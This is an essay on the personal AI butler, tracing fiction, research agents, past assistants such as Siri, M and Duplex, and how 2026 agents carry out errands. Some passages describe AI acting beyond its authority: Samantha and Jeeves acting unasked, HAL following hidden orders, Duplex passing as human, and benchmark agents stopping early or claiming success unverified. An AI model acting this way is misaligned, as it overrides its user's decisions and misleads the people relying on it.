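# How close current AI agents come to the personal AI butler

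## What has the imagined AI butler been expected to do?

An AI butler is imagined software that runs errands for one person, knows that person's habits and wishes, and works unsupervised. The character comes from novels and films. Computer scientists have been describing what such software should do since the 1960s, and in 2026 several large companies began selling products that they describe in much the same terms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, introduced the company's new agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026 as helpers "inspired by the cool versions of what we all watched in movies" (Huamani, 2026, *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*). He told the audience that they could give a dot ambitious work as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

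Mark Zuckerberg had gone further seven weeks earlier. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August, he promises everyone an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" on relationships, health, career, finances, home management and hobbies. He writes that his own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives feedback, flags interesting information and helps him prototype ideas. His daughter loves to bake, so it also plans recipes for the two of them each weekend, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake.

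### Answering and acting

A model is the trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reads input and produces text, decisions and actions. A chatbot lets the user exchange text with a model. If the user asks for a dentist, the model lists three, and the user has to call them. An AI agent runs a model in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a calendar. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, without a new instruction from the user for each step. Asked for a dentist, an agent can find a free afternoon, book the appointment and add it to the calendar. OpenAI's products have moved from chatbot towards agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* contrasts a ChatGPT that can answer almost anything with one that turns a goal into completed work.

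A personal agent is an AI agent that acts for one person across that person's accounts, files and contacts. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, told the Financial Times he wants one that helps "across everything in your life", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. In delegated work, a person hands over a task with a goal and judges the result, without supervising each step. The instructions for a dot in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) follow that pattern. The user sets a goal, links the relevant apps and decides which actions the dot may take without asking.

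### The servant in fiction

The usual reference for an AI butler is Jeeves, whom P. G. Wodehouse wrote about from 1915 to 1974. Strictly, Jeeves is a valet, who looks after one man, the idle and wealthy Bertie Wooster, whereas a butler runs a household. Most personal agents also serve one person. In "Jeeves Takes Charge" (1916), an agency sends Jeeves to Wooster's flat, where he mixes a hangover cure before Wooster has asked for anything. Later in the story, Wooster's fiancée wants Wooster to destroy his uncle's scandalous memoirs, but Jeeves, who thinks her unsuitable, ends the engagement by posting the manuscript to the publisher. In "Bertie Changes His Mind" (1922), Wooster is considering living with his sister and three nieces. Jeeves dislikes the idea, so he arranges for Wooster to address a roomful of schoolgirls, an ordeal that makes Wooster give up the plan.

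Jeeves, the model servant of English fiction, acts without permission, and at least once for his own comfort. The stories stay funny because Wodehouse makes sure that Jeeves is right about what Wooster needs, but no software company can guarantee that its agent will be right about what a user needs.

The films that Altman's audience grew up with each show different parts of the character. JARVIS, in *Iron Man* (2008), runs Tony Stark's house and workshop. Stark settles the design of a suit of armour and goes to a party, and the suit is ready when he wants it. When he insists on flying an earlier version, JARVIS objects that the calculations are unfinished, then does as he asks. Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), sorts through years of Theodore Twombly's email in moments. Later she picks the best of his letters and sends them to a publisher without telling him, and the publisher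 accepts them. She also turns out to be talking to 8,316 other people at the same time.

HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a servant remembered mostly for disobeying an order to open the pod bay doors, but two earlier details matter more here. HAL boasts that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, then predicts the failure of a part in which the astronauts can find no fault. The mission's planners on Earth have also told HAL the true purpose of the voyage while hiding it from the two men HAL appears to serve.

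### The engineers' versions

In April 1968, the month *2001* opened, J. C. R. Licklider of MIT and Robert W. Taylor, who ran the computing office of the US Defense Department's research agency, published "The Computer as a Communication Device". Most of the paper is about how people might communicate and work together through linked computers, what that would cost and how it might change society. A few paragraphs describe OLIVER, an "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder" named after the AI pioneer Oliver Selfridge. History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET* ranks this among the clearest early descriptions of a computerised personal assistant.

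An OLIVER would live in the network and handle minor matters for its "principal", the person it works for. On command, it would take notes, or refrain from taking them, on what that person did, read and bought. It would know which people were the principal's friends and which were only acquaintances, whom the principal looked up to, what the principal would do for each person and how urgently, and who was allowed to open which personal files. It would also know the employer's rules on proprietary information and the government's rules on secrets. Licklider and Taylor expected readers to object that this was just a secretary, and replied that secretaries would have OLIVERs too. They wrote only briefly about how the program would come to know all this, saying that some of it would develop through "learning", which they put in quotation marks.

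Apple put such an assistant on film in 1987. *Knowledge Navigator*, which lasts about five minutes, shows a professor checking messages, doing research and talking by video to a colleague in Brazil, with the help of an on-screen agent called Phil. Its creative director, Hugh Dubberly, had six weeks and $60,000 to make it. His *Making Knowledge Navigator* (2024) lists Licklider and Taylor's paper among the ideas circulating at the time, and *2001* and *Star Trek* among the inspirations, so engineers and filmmakers were borrowing from each other. Apple was about to address a conference of university computing people, many of whom were saying that the company had no vision. Bud Colligan, who paid for the film out of Apple's higher-education marketing budget, recalls in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* that it "had nothing to do with our product strategy".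 The press still hailed it as Apple's vision. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes coming across the film while arguing about whether the word "agents" means anything useful, and being struck by how close the newest AI demonstrations had come to it.

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, brought the butler into the engineering literature. In *Less Is More* (1995), he asks for a computer like a well-trained English butler, who answers the phone, recognises the callers, disturbs you only when appropriate and may tell a white lie on your behalf. He mainly argues that such a person is useful because of the knowledge you share and because they use it in your interest. If your secretary fell ill, it would not help if the agency sent Albert Einstein. On this view, a more intelligent model does not by itself make a better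 butler. Negroponte therefore wanted agents with expertise in both a subject and the user's relation to it, as a good cook knows both food and what you like to eat.

Mark Weiser, who led the work on "ubiquitous computing" at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected to Negroponte's butler metaphor in a 1992 talk, *Ubiquitous Computing and Interface Agents*. Weiser (1992) calls the human being as a model for the ideal computer "an appealing panacea, and so dangerous", and prefers things we are unaware of, such as eyeballs and hands. Unlike a hand, even a good butler has to be briefed and listened to, so a personal agent that sends forty polite messages a day adds to its user's work.

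Sherry Turkle of MIT objects instead to the choice of what to delegate. She told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, that Zuckerberg's agent would take over "things that other people savor". Negroponte had answered this objection thirty years earlier by saying that delegating the cooking leaves you free to cook when you want to rather than because you have to. In Zuckerberg's example, the father and daughter still bake, but the agent picks the recipe and comments on the baking, and it isn't clear that anyone found either task a burden. Turkle's objection is more about what people should want from a butler than about whether one can be built, and it is a reason for a butler not to do too much unasked.

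The most detailed errand in this literature is in *The Semantic Web* (2001), which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, wrote with Hendler and Lassila. In their imagined example, a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, need to arrange a course of physiotherapy for their mother. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent and finds providers within 20 miles of her mother's home that her mother's insurance covers and that are rated very good or better. It then matches their free appointments against Pete's and Lucy's diaries. A plan arrives in a few minutes, but Pete dislikes it because he would have to drive home across town in the rush hour. His agent searches again under stricter limits. Lucy's agent trusts Pete's agent for this task and shares the data it has already sorted. The second plan uses a closer clinic, but Pete's agent warns that he must move some less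 important appointments and that the clinic is missing from the insurer's list, though the agent has verified its status by other means. Lucy accepts the plan.

Berners-Lee and his colleagues thought this possible without AI "on the scale of 2001's Hal". Their agents could be fairly simple because clinics, insurers and doctors would label their web pages so that programs could interpret them, and digitally sign their statements so that an agent could check who had made them. This approach focuses on preparing the rest of the world for the agent, whereas Negroponte focused on teaching the agent about its user.

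### Six duties

These writers disagree on method, but they describe overlapping jobs, and six duties cover nearly everything they ask for. The exception is physical chores, such as Jeeves's drinks and JARVIS's metalwork. Household robots are a separate subject, so this comparison includes agents that order flour but not machines that knead dough.

The butler is expected, first, to carry out errands. The physiotherapy case shows why this is harder than it sounds, because one request involves a doctor, an insurer, several clinics and two diaries, each with its own system. The case is also a good test. An agent passes if, told only that Mom needs physiotherapy every other week, it books appointments that the clinic has recorded, the insurance covers and both children can drive to.

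A butler is also expected to be dependable, because an errand is worth much less if the user has to check it afterwards. Suppose that an agent gets 95% of errands right and its user gives it twenty a week. If failures are independent, the chance of a week with no failures is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. At 99% it is about 82%, and at 99.9% about 98%. The user cannot tell beforehand which errands went wrong, so with the 95% agent all twenty need checking. Researchers estimate such rates with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare models. A butler has to meet a stricter standard than a high score. The user should be able to stop checking for a month and find at the end that nothing had gone wrong that checking would have caught.

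Jeeves's hangover cure is pure anticipation, since it meets a want that nobody has stated. OLIVER keeps a long file on its user for the same purpose. Negroponte's butler also needs good timing, because a servant who interrupts with every possible need is no use. If an airline cancels the user's morning flight overnight, a good agent will have found a seat that still makes the meeting and have it ready to confirm by breakfast. It won't mention other overnight changes that don't matter.

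Samantha's letter to the publisher is also an example of anticipation, but it violates the next duty, discretion, which means staying within one's authority and keeping confidences. She guessed correctly what Twombly would like, but the letters were private and the decision was his. Discretion matters more as an agent learns more about its user. Negroponte wrote in a 1994 essay for Wired (preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database) that enough butlers and maids have testified against former employers to show that our most trusted agents "know the most about us". Licklider and Taylor wanted each user to control access to personal files, so that one colleague might read a file and another might run it without reading it. Zuckerberg proposes a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what the agent knows. One test of discretion is to have the agent arrange a dinner for under $200 with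 a colleague who asks why Tuesday is impossible. The agent should stay within the budget and say that Tuesday is taken without mentioning the user's appointment at the clinic.

For an agent to have standing with third parties, other people must accept what it does as the act of its user, as tradesmen accept an order from Jeeves. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, remarked in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that people at the company dislike getting a request from a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would happily do the same work for the coworker. The agent must also be working for its user and nobody else, which is where HAL fails, and on one occasion Jeeves. Zuckerberg defines alignment, the field's word for getting AI to pursue the right goals, as helping each person achieve their own goals rather than Meta's. He argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so the problem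 will have been solved once billions are using and scrutinising them. Meta's own history gives reason to doubt this. Facebook already had some two billion users in 2018, when it acknowledged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million of them, as Osmonbekov recalls. When an agent books a hotel room, the hotel must honour the booking as if the guest had made it, and the agent must choose the same hotel even if a rival is paying its maker a commission.

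The last expectation is open-ended work, which Altman had in mind when he spoke of a chief of staff. The physiotherapy errand has many steps, but Lucy can say at the start what a good result looks like. A user can't do that when asking a chief of staff to find out why sales in Spain have fallen and bring the board a plan by the end of the month. The chief of staff has to decide what to look into, whom to ask, when to drop a line of inquiry, and what would count as an answer. The work succeeds if the user could present the plan to the board with no more rework than a capable human deputy's would need. This is hard to benchmark because two good plans may have little in common, and the scoring rule has to allow for both.

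## Why did earlier digital assistants fall short?

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and colleagues at MIT's Media Lab built software that learned to assist people by watching them work. Later assistants have run into at least one of the two problems identified in her best-known account of that work, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (July 1994), and summarised in Brandeis University's course notes, *Agents*. The first problem is competence, or how an agent gets the knowledge to decide when to help, what to help with and how. The second is trust, or how to make a user comfortable delegating to the agent.

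### An agent that watched its user

Other researchers had tried to supply the knowledge by hand. Some asked users to write their own rules, so users had to spot where an agent could help, program it and keep the rules up to date. Others had engineers write down what an assistant should know. For an agent to forward a message about a meeting, the engineers had to tell it that people may have assistants, that this user's assistant is called George, and that George needs the schedule. Maes observes in *Intelligent Software* that forty years of such efforts had produced no agent that anyone could buy.

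Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe the alternative. Their e-mail agent stored each message as a set of features, such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user had replied, together with what the user then did with it. When a new message came in, the agent found the most similar past cases, typically five. It gave more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well, and chose the action that the closest cases favoured. Then it computed how far to rely on that choice:

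confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/N

N is the number of past cases consulted. Among the cases within a set distance of the new message, n₁ is the number in which the user took the predicted action, and n₂ is the number in which the user did something else. The distances to the nearest case of each kind are d₁ and d₂. Suppose a newsletter arrives and all five cases are close enough to count. The user filed four of them, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and left one in the inbox, at 0.8. Confidence is then about 0.94. If a stranger's message arrives and only two of the five cases are close enough, at 0.6 and 0.7, and the user took a different action in each, confidence is about 0.06.

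The agent suggested an action when its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold. It acted without asking when its confidence was above a higher "do-it" threshold, and added the action to a report for the user to inspect. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so deleting a message could require more confidence than filing it. The agent could also justify a suggestion by showing the user the earlier cases it was based on.

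Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents, all built on the same design, on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, and they had low confidence in almost all of their wrong ones, which makes a do-it threshold safe to use. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok concede that real people would probably slow the learning down because they are less consistent.

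The method also limited what such an agent could do. The agent started with no knowledge, needed behaviour that repeated, and could propose only actions it had seen its user take. It could learn to file letters from a clinic, but it could not arrange a first course of physiotherapy. It also needed access to the software, which the MIT team provided by writing the mail and calendar programs themselves. In 1995 Maes expected the mail agent to become a product within about two years, according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. The learning software that did reach almost every inbox was the spam filter, which only has to classify messages as spam or not.

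### Delegation or control

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland doubted that people should want such agents at all. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for software in which the user points at visible objects, sees the result at once and can reverse it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates between him and Maes. Shneiderman argued that people trust what they can predict. He said that pilots and nuclear operators tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, and so lose its help in an emergency. He also thought that talk of autonomous agents let people avoid responsibility for what their computers did.

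Maes replied that nobody could lay out the whole web as a display with sliders, because it had no structure and changed all the time. She added that people also delegate jobs they could do themselves. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, "I still wouldn't fix it."

A colleague used Shneiderman's camera to photograph one of the debates, and most of the pictures came out blurred because the autofocus had picked the poster behind the speakers. The colleague hadn't known that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself, the photographer and the manufacturer. Maes had anticipated the problem of assigning blame in a 1995 interview, quoted by Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* She said people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its user didn't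 want.

By the end the two had moved closer together. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software as long as it worked beneath a predictable interface, and Maes insisted that agents should add to good interfaces, not replace them. More importantly for a butler, Maes conceded that she had concentrated on tasks where errors do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman's objection therefore still applied to many of the errands people most want to hand over, such as booking travel or arranging medical care, where errors have serious consequences.

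### From CALO to Siri

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, made the largest attempt to solve the competence problem. From 2003 it paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to lead work on CALO, the "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". The programme that included CALO lasted five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*. In Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), William Mark, who led CALO, says it was designed to learn because entering everything an assistant needs to know is an enormous burden, and without learning the knowledge goes out of date.

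CALO used e-mail patterns to identify which people and projects mattered to its user. It transcribed meetings and turned them into to-do lists, and a user could teach it routines such as buying books online or finding a bed and breakfast. According to MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007), the researchers wanted all this in one system because speech recognition alone made poor transcripts, which CALO could improve by drawing on what it knew about the people in the room, their documents and their slang. This design also made CALO hard to finish, because each part had to build on the noisy, uncertain conclusions of the others. Four years in, the version closest to release was CALO Express, a lightweight selection of features for Microsoft programs such as Outlook. Trust was also a problem. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton,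 2008) studied people testing CALO and identified eight themes that affected their trust in it.

SRI spun off a company called Siri in 2007. Apple bought it in April 2010 and put its assistant on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, according to SRI's *Siri*. To make the product work for millions of strangers, Siri's developers relied much less on learning about each user and much more on subjects they had prepared in advance. Amazon's Alexa, which followed in 2014, used a similar method. It turned speech into text and matched the text to one of a fixed list of "intents", the things it could do. Each intent had "slots", the details it needed before it could act.

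In the request "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at seven", the intent is to book a table, and the slots are the party size, restaurant, day and time. Once all four are filled, a program sends them to a booking service. If the speaker leaves out the party size, the assistant asks for it.

Suppose the user says, "Book the place we went for Anna's birthday, early enough for Dad to catch the last train." A human secretary would look up the birthday in the diary, check the timetable and count back from the train. The assistant may recognise that the user wants to book a restaurant, but "the place we went for Anna's birthday" is not a restaurant's name, and the time depends on a timetable that the booking program doesn't use. Siri would then typically offer a web search or apologise.

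Adding intents did not solve this. By 2019 outside developers had written more than 100,000 "skills" for Alexa, but each was largely a separate program with its own list of intents. Programmers could not write every combination in advance, because even a hundred intents make 9,900 ordered pairs, and an errand like the physiotherapy booking needs a much longer sequence.

### The people behind Facebook M

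In 2015 Facebook tried to move beyond the fixed list by using human workers. Users of M, its assistant in the Messenger app, could type almost any request. The software drafted a reply, and a contractor either sent it or wrote a better one, as BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* describes. M booked restaurants and flights, argued with a cable company and had parrots sent to a rival newsroom. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* reports that Facebook recorded every step the contractors took so that the software could learn to replace them.

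The test group was small. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* puts it at about 2,000 people in California, while WIRED reported 10,000. Messenger had 700 million users, and Luckerson (2015) pointed out at the time that a service that relied on human workers could not grow to that size. If each user had sent M one request a month, and each request had taken a contractor five minutes, Facebook would have needed about 365,000 full-time contractors. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, expected to employ "thousands", according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. So the plan depended on software doing nearly all the work. A person familiar with M told WIRED that it never automated more than 30% of requests, which on the same assumptions would still leave about 255,000 contractors.

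Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018. It published no financial accounts for the service and said only that it had learned a lot about what people wanted from an assistant. It kept "M suggestions", which offered ready-made replies and prompts inside Messenger conversations. This was a return to a short list of things that software could do cheaply. M showed that people would use an assistant that understood them, but Facebook could not yet provide that understanding without paying someone to handle each request.

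Even with people helping, M could not do some tasks. Luckerson reports that it could not fulfil a journalist's request to call an Uber. A contractor would have understood the request, so the obstacle was probably access to the journalist's account.

### Duplex and the narrow telephone call

Google demonstrated Duplex in May 2018 by playing recordings in which it phoned a hair salon and a restaurant. It said "um" and coped with interruptions, and the people who answered appeared not to realise they were talking to software. After critics objected to the deception, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

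Google's engineers said they had restricted Duplex to a few kinds of call, such as booking a table or asking about holiday opening hours, and trained it intensively on each. Restaurant calls suit this approach because few things can happen in them. The restaurant has a table, offers another time, asks how many people are coming or says that it doesn't take bookings. Duplex could not hold a general conversation, and it was designed to hand over to a human operator when it could not handle a call.

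Google still needed those operators a year later. It told The New York Times in May 2019 that people placed about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest. A person therefore took part in roughly 36% of calls, even though these calls were among the simplest errands a butler could run.

### Language models without the rest

The public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the fixed list of intents look obsolete. Its language model, trained on vast amounts of text, could understand requests that no programmer had foreseen. Two start-ups built gadgets around this ability and began shipping them in April 2024.

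Humane's AI Pin, a $699 badge with a $24 monthly subscription, was meant to take over much of what people do on a phone. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong. At launch it could not set a timer or read or add to the user's calendar, so it could not answer questions about the user's schedule, however they were phrased. Humane sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million in February 2025 and switched the pins off ten days later.

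Rabbit said that the "large action model" in its $199 R1 would learn to operate apps as people do, so app makers would not have to build links to it. But at launch the device worked with only four services: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney.

Apple had the access that both start-ups lacked, because it controls the phone. In June 2024 it showed a Siri that could answer "When is my mom's flight landing?" by finding the flight in the user's messages or e-mail and checking its current status. In March 2025 it postponed the feature. That month, Bloomberg reported that Apple staff had heard in a meeting that the new functions worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. At 80%, a user who hands over twenty errands a week has about a 1% chance of a week without a failure. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later told staff that the company had tried to combine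 the system for Siri's existing commands with one based on language models, but the result would not reach the quality Apple wanted.

Language models removed the obstacle that stopped Siri and Alexa, and much of the one that made M so expensive. They come with general knowledge that CALO's builders would have had to enter or have the system learn, and they can break the request about Anna's birthday into a diary search, a timetable check and a booking, even though nobody has programmed that combination. But they can't identify the restaurant without access to the diary, and they can't book it unless the restaurant's system accepts the booking.

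Assistants built on language models in one respect gave users less basis for trust than Maes's agent did. Her agent could show the past cases behind a suggestion, and anyone could recompute its confidence score. A language model can explain its choice fluently, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the choice. Users therefore have less information than Maes's users had in 1993 for setting the do-it threshold, the confidence level above which an agent acts without asking, and they are delegating errands in which mistakes can do far more harm.

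## How does a personal agent carry out an errand?

When the check-engine light came on in Josh Woodward's minivan, he asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early service appointment for Friday. In less than five minutes, Gemini looked up the dealerships on Google Maps, phoned both at once, waited on hold, booked an appointment and added it to his calendar, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, told the story in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) to announce new features, so this is an example the company chose to show. It is still useful to examine because the errand required a map, a calendar and a telephone, none of which a language model can operate by itself.

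### From the request to the calendar entry

Ordinary software called a harness connects the model to its tools. The harness sends the model the request and a description of each tool. To use a tool, the model writes a command in a fixed format, such as the name of the map search followed by "Honda dealership near home". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the record of the task and sends the whole record back to the model, which chooses the next command.

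The published accounts give only the main events of Woodward's errand. The table fills in the messages that a model and its tools would normally exchange.

| Step | What the model receives | What it decides | Which tool runs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dealerships | The request and the list of tools | It needs two telephone numbers | Google Maps search | Names, distances and numbers |
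| Read the diary | The dealerships' details | It should ask only for times when Woodward is free | Google Calendar | Friday's appointments |
| Prepare the calls | Friday's free times | What to ask for and which alternatives to accept | A brief on Woodward's screen | His approval or changes |
| Phone | The brief, then the receptionists' words | Whether an offer fits the brief | Google's calling system, Duplex | A summary and transcript of each call |
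| Record the booking | The agreed time | The calendar needs a new entry | Google Calendar | The saved entry |
| Report | The saved entry | Nothing is left to do | None | Nothing; the user gets a message |

Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that the appointment fitted Woodward's availability on Google Calendar, so Gemini must have checked the calendar before settling on a time. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), Gemini shows the user the phone number and the information it will share before it dials, and the user can then add, for example, that a table at 7:30 would do as well as one at 7:00.

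Engineers often describe this cycle as a loop of observing, reasoning, acting and checking. The loop lets an agent cope with events that no programmer listed in advance. If one dealership is closed on Fridays, that fact enters the record and the model can look for a third dealership. Checking takes an extra step, since an agent that has saved the appointment for eight in the evening instead of eight in the morning will catch the error only if it reads the entry that comes back.

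Phoning both dealerships at once is faster than phoning them in turn, but the agent could book two appointments. If both receptionists offer eight o'clock, either the two calls have to share information while they are in progress so that the agent accepts only one offer, or the agent has to call one dealership back and cancel. Newsroom America reports only that Gemini booked a time, not how it handled this problem.

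Many runs fail because the agent stops too early. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) tested six models on 184 personal tasks on a simulated computer. Every model had instructions not to stop until it had produced and verified what the user asked for. Stopping too early was still the most common cause of failure, accounting for 354 of the 884 unmet requirements the paper classified. In another 323 cases, the agent finished without opening an app that the task required. The equivalent in Woodward's errand would be an agent that makes the booking and reports success without ever opening the calendar.

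### Connectors, screens and telephones

Gemini used Maps and Calendar through connectors, the easiest kind of access. A connector is a direct software link through which an agent reads or changes data in another service. To add the appointment, the agent sends a title, a date, and a start and end time, and the calendar returns either the new entry or an error message. This normally takes seconds, and the agent has no page layout to misread. The typical mistake is a valid command with the wrong content, such as an appointment on the wrong Friday, which the calendar will accept.

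An agent can use a connector only where someone has built one, and only for the actions its builders included. Gemini connects with more than 60 popular apps, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*. Luis A. (2026), in *OpenAI presenta Dots*, puts the figure at more than 4,000 for Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Even the longer list is unlikely to include small local businesses, such as a neighbourhood garage.

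Where no connector exists, an agent can operate a website or program as a person does, which engineers call computer use. In the harness that Jang and colleagues used, the model receives a 1,280-by-800-pixel screenshot of a Linux desktop. It replies with an action, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing, pressing a key, scrolling, dragging, waiting, requesting another screenshot, or marking the task as finished or impossible. The harness performs the action and sends a new screenshot. Each call to the model counts as one turn, and the harness ends the run after 100 turns.

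Small errands take many actions. To reserve a table, the agent has to find the restaurant's page, open the date menu, pick the day, pick the time, enter the number of guests and confirm. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test, averaged 46.5 actions per task. One of its successful runs took 99 actions across ten apps, just within the limit.

Computer use reaches far more businesses than connectors do, because most companies that take orders online have a page designed for people. But computer use is slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, down from about 75 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times come from simulations of how quickly the models respond.

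Misplaced clicks are one source of error. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right spot on crowded screens of professional software, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. A bad click often does little harm, since the next screenshot shows the wrong page and the model can go back. Giving up caused more failures among the agents that Jang and colleagues tested. In 129 cases, they quit when they hit an obstacle such as a slow page, a pop-up, an error message or a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In another 47, they left the output unfinished, such as a spreadsheet they opened but never saved.

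An agent that can make phone calls can book with businesses that have no online booking system. In 2018, Google's Duplex needed separate training for each kind of call. By 2022, GeekRadar reports, Google was using a general language model on live calls, while other software still tracked how far the conversation had got. The current version can work from a written description of the job that includes acceptable alternatives, so it can handle a receptionist who offers half past eight instead of eight without Google's engineers having prepared for that kind of reply.

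Phone calls also pose problems that web pages don't. A pause may mean that the receptionist is looking something up, and a second voice may belong to a customer at the counter. Google uses specialist audio and timing models alongside Gemini to judge when to speak, but GeekRadar points out that its engineers' account gives no success rate for bookings in noisy restaurants. If the business asks for something the user's instructions don't cover, Gemini ends the call and reports back. Gemini and the business can also misunderstand what they have agreed, so GeekRadar advises users to read the transcript, particularly if the restaurant offered only a place on its waiting list.

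*Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google began an experiment on its Pixel 11 phones in which Gemini works through telephone menus and waits on hold. Gemini calls only verified businesses with US numbers, and *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) lists five states where the feature is unavailable: Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

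Jang and colleagues' test allows a rough comparison of direct access with clicking. Besides using the screen, its agents could type commands into a shell to request an app's data, much as a connector would. Adding the shell raised the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in full by 5.4 percentage points, on a single run of each task. But Jang and colleagues had told the model to read data through the shell and make changes on the screen. In a preliminary run without that advice, GPT-5.5 did much worse with the shell than without it, because a model in this position tends to work out an answer and stop before doing what the user asked. A much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, mixed up the two tools' command formats and lost most of its score.

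Claude Opus 4.6 had a related weakness. On one task it made 55 rounds of data requests to a project-planning app but never opened the three projects the scoring rule required. That might have satisfied a user who wanted only the information, so part of the fault lies with the scoring. But to move an appointment or send a message, an agent has to take action as well as read data.

### The agent's own computer

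An agent that works by clicking needs its own screen, because the user is normally using theirs. OpenAI therefore gives each Dot its own virtual Linux computer, as Voorhees (2026) describes in *OpenAI's Dots*. A virtual computer is a share of a machine in a data centre that behaves like a separate computer, with its own files, programs and browser. Google reserves a virtual machine for each account to run its Gemini tasks. This lets the agent work without taking over the user's mouse and continue after the user shuts the laptop. It also limits the damage if the agent downloads something malicious, because the user's files are stored elsewhere.

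For the same reason, the agent's computer starts out with none of the user's documents and a browser that isn't logged in anywhere. Rijo reports that Gemini can sign into websites with passwords the user has stored with Google. A Dot starts with access to little more than its own machine and the tools the user allows, and asks for more when a task requires it. Voorhees found that these requests came at a natural pace and didn't annoy him.

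Voorhees could also give his Dot access to his Mac. The agent can then open files saved there and use programs that its Linux machine lacks, but the Mac has to be running with the ChatGPT app open. A Dot can connect to only one Mac at a time, and Voorhees had to grant permission from that Mac. He keeps scripts on two small Macs that act as servers. To have the Dot make an update on one of them while he was in a coffee shop, he would first have to connect to that Mac remotely and authorise the Dot there. Mistakes also matter more because the agent is handling the user's original files.

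Google too was testing a task mode in Gemini's desktop app in September, with settings that control which programs Gemini may operate, according to *Gemini's next desktop upgrade could let it handle tasks across your apps* (Keverenge, 2026).

### Working while the user is away

An always-on agent's model can be idle between tasks while ordinary software waits to start it again. In a scheduled wake-up, that software starts a run at a set time and sends the model its saved instructions and any notes from earlier runs. Gemini can work in the background or on a recurring schedule, according to MobileSyrup's *Tasks in Gemini is now in Canada, can do your busywork* (2026).

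An event trigger starts a run when something happens, such as a message arriving. Gemini has a simple form of this in the United States, where users can forward an e-mail to a Gemini address and have the agent act on it. The user still has to notice the e-mail first, whereas a full trigger would monitor the inbox directly.

Suppose the dealership writes to Woodward on Thursday evening to move his appointment. An agent triggered by incoming mail could respond within minutes. One that runs at seven each morning would find the message on the day of the appointment, perhaps too late to arrange another. An agent with neither a trigger nor a schedule would learn of the change only when Woodward mentioned it.

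In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can send a question to a user who is asleep or in a meeting and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes sensible assumptions about minor points but waits for an answer before making decisions with serious consequences.

### What the model can keep in view

A model retains nothing between turns, so the harness must resend whatever it needs from earlier ones. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Tokens are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and images take up tokens too. Woodward's errand fits easily because its record is a few search results and two short calls. An hour of clicking is harder to fit because every turn adds a screenshot.

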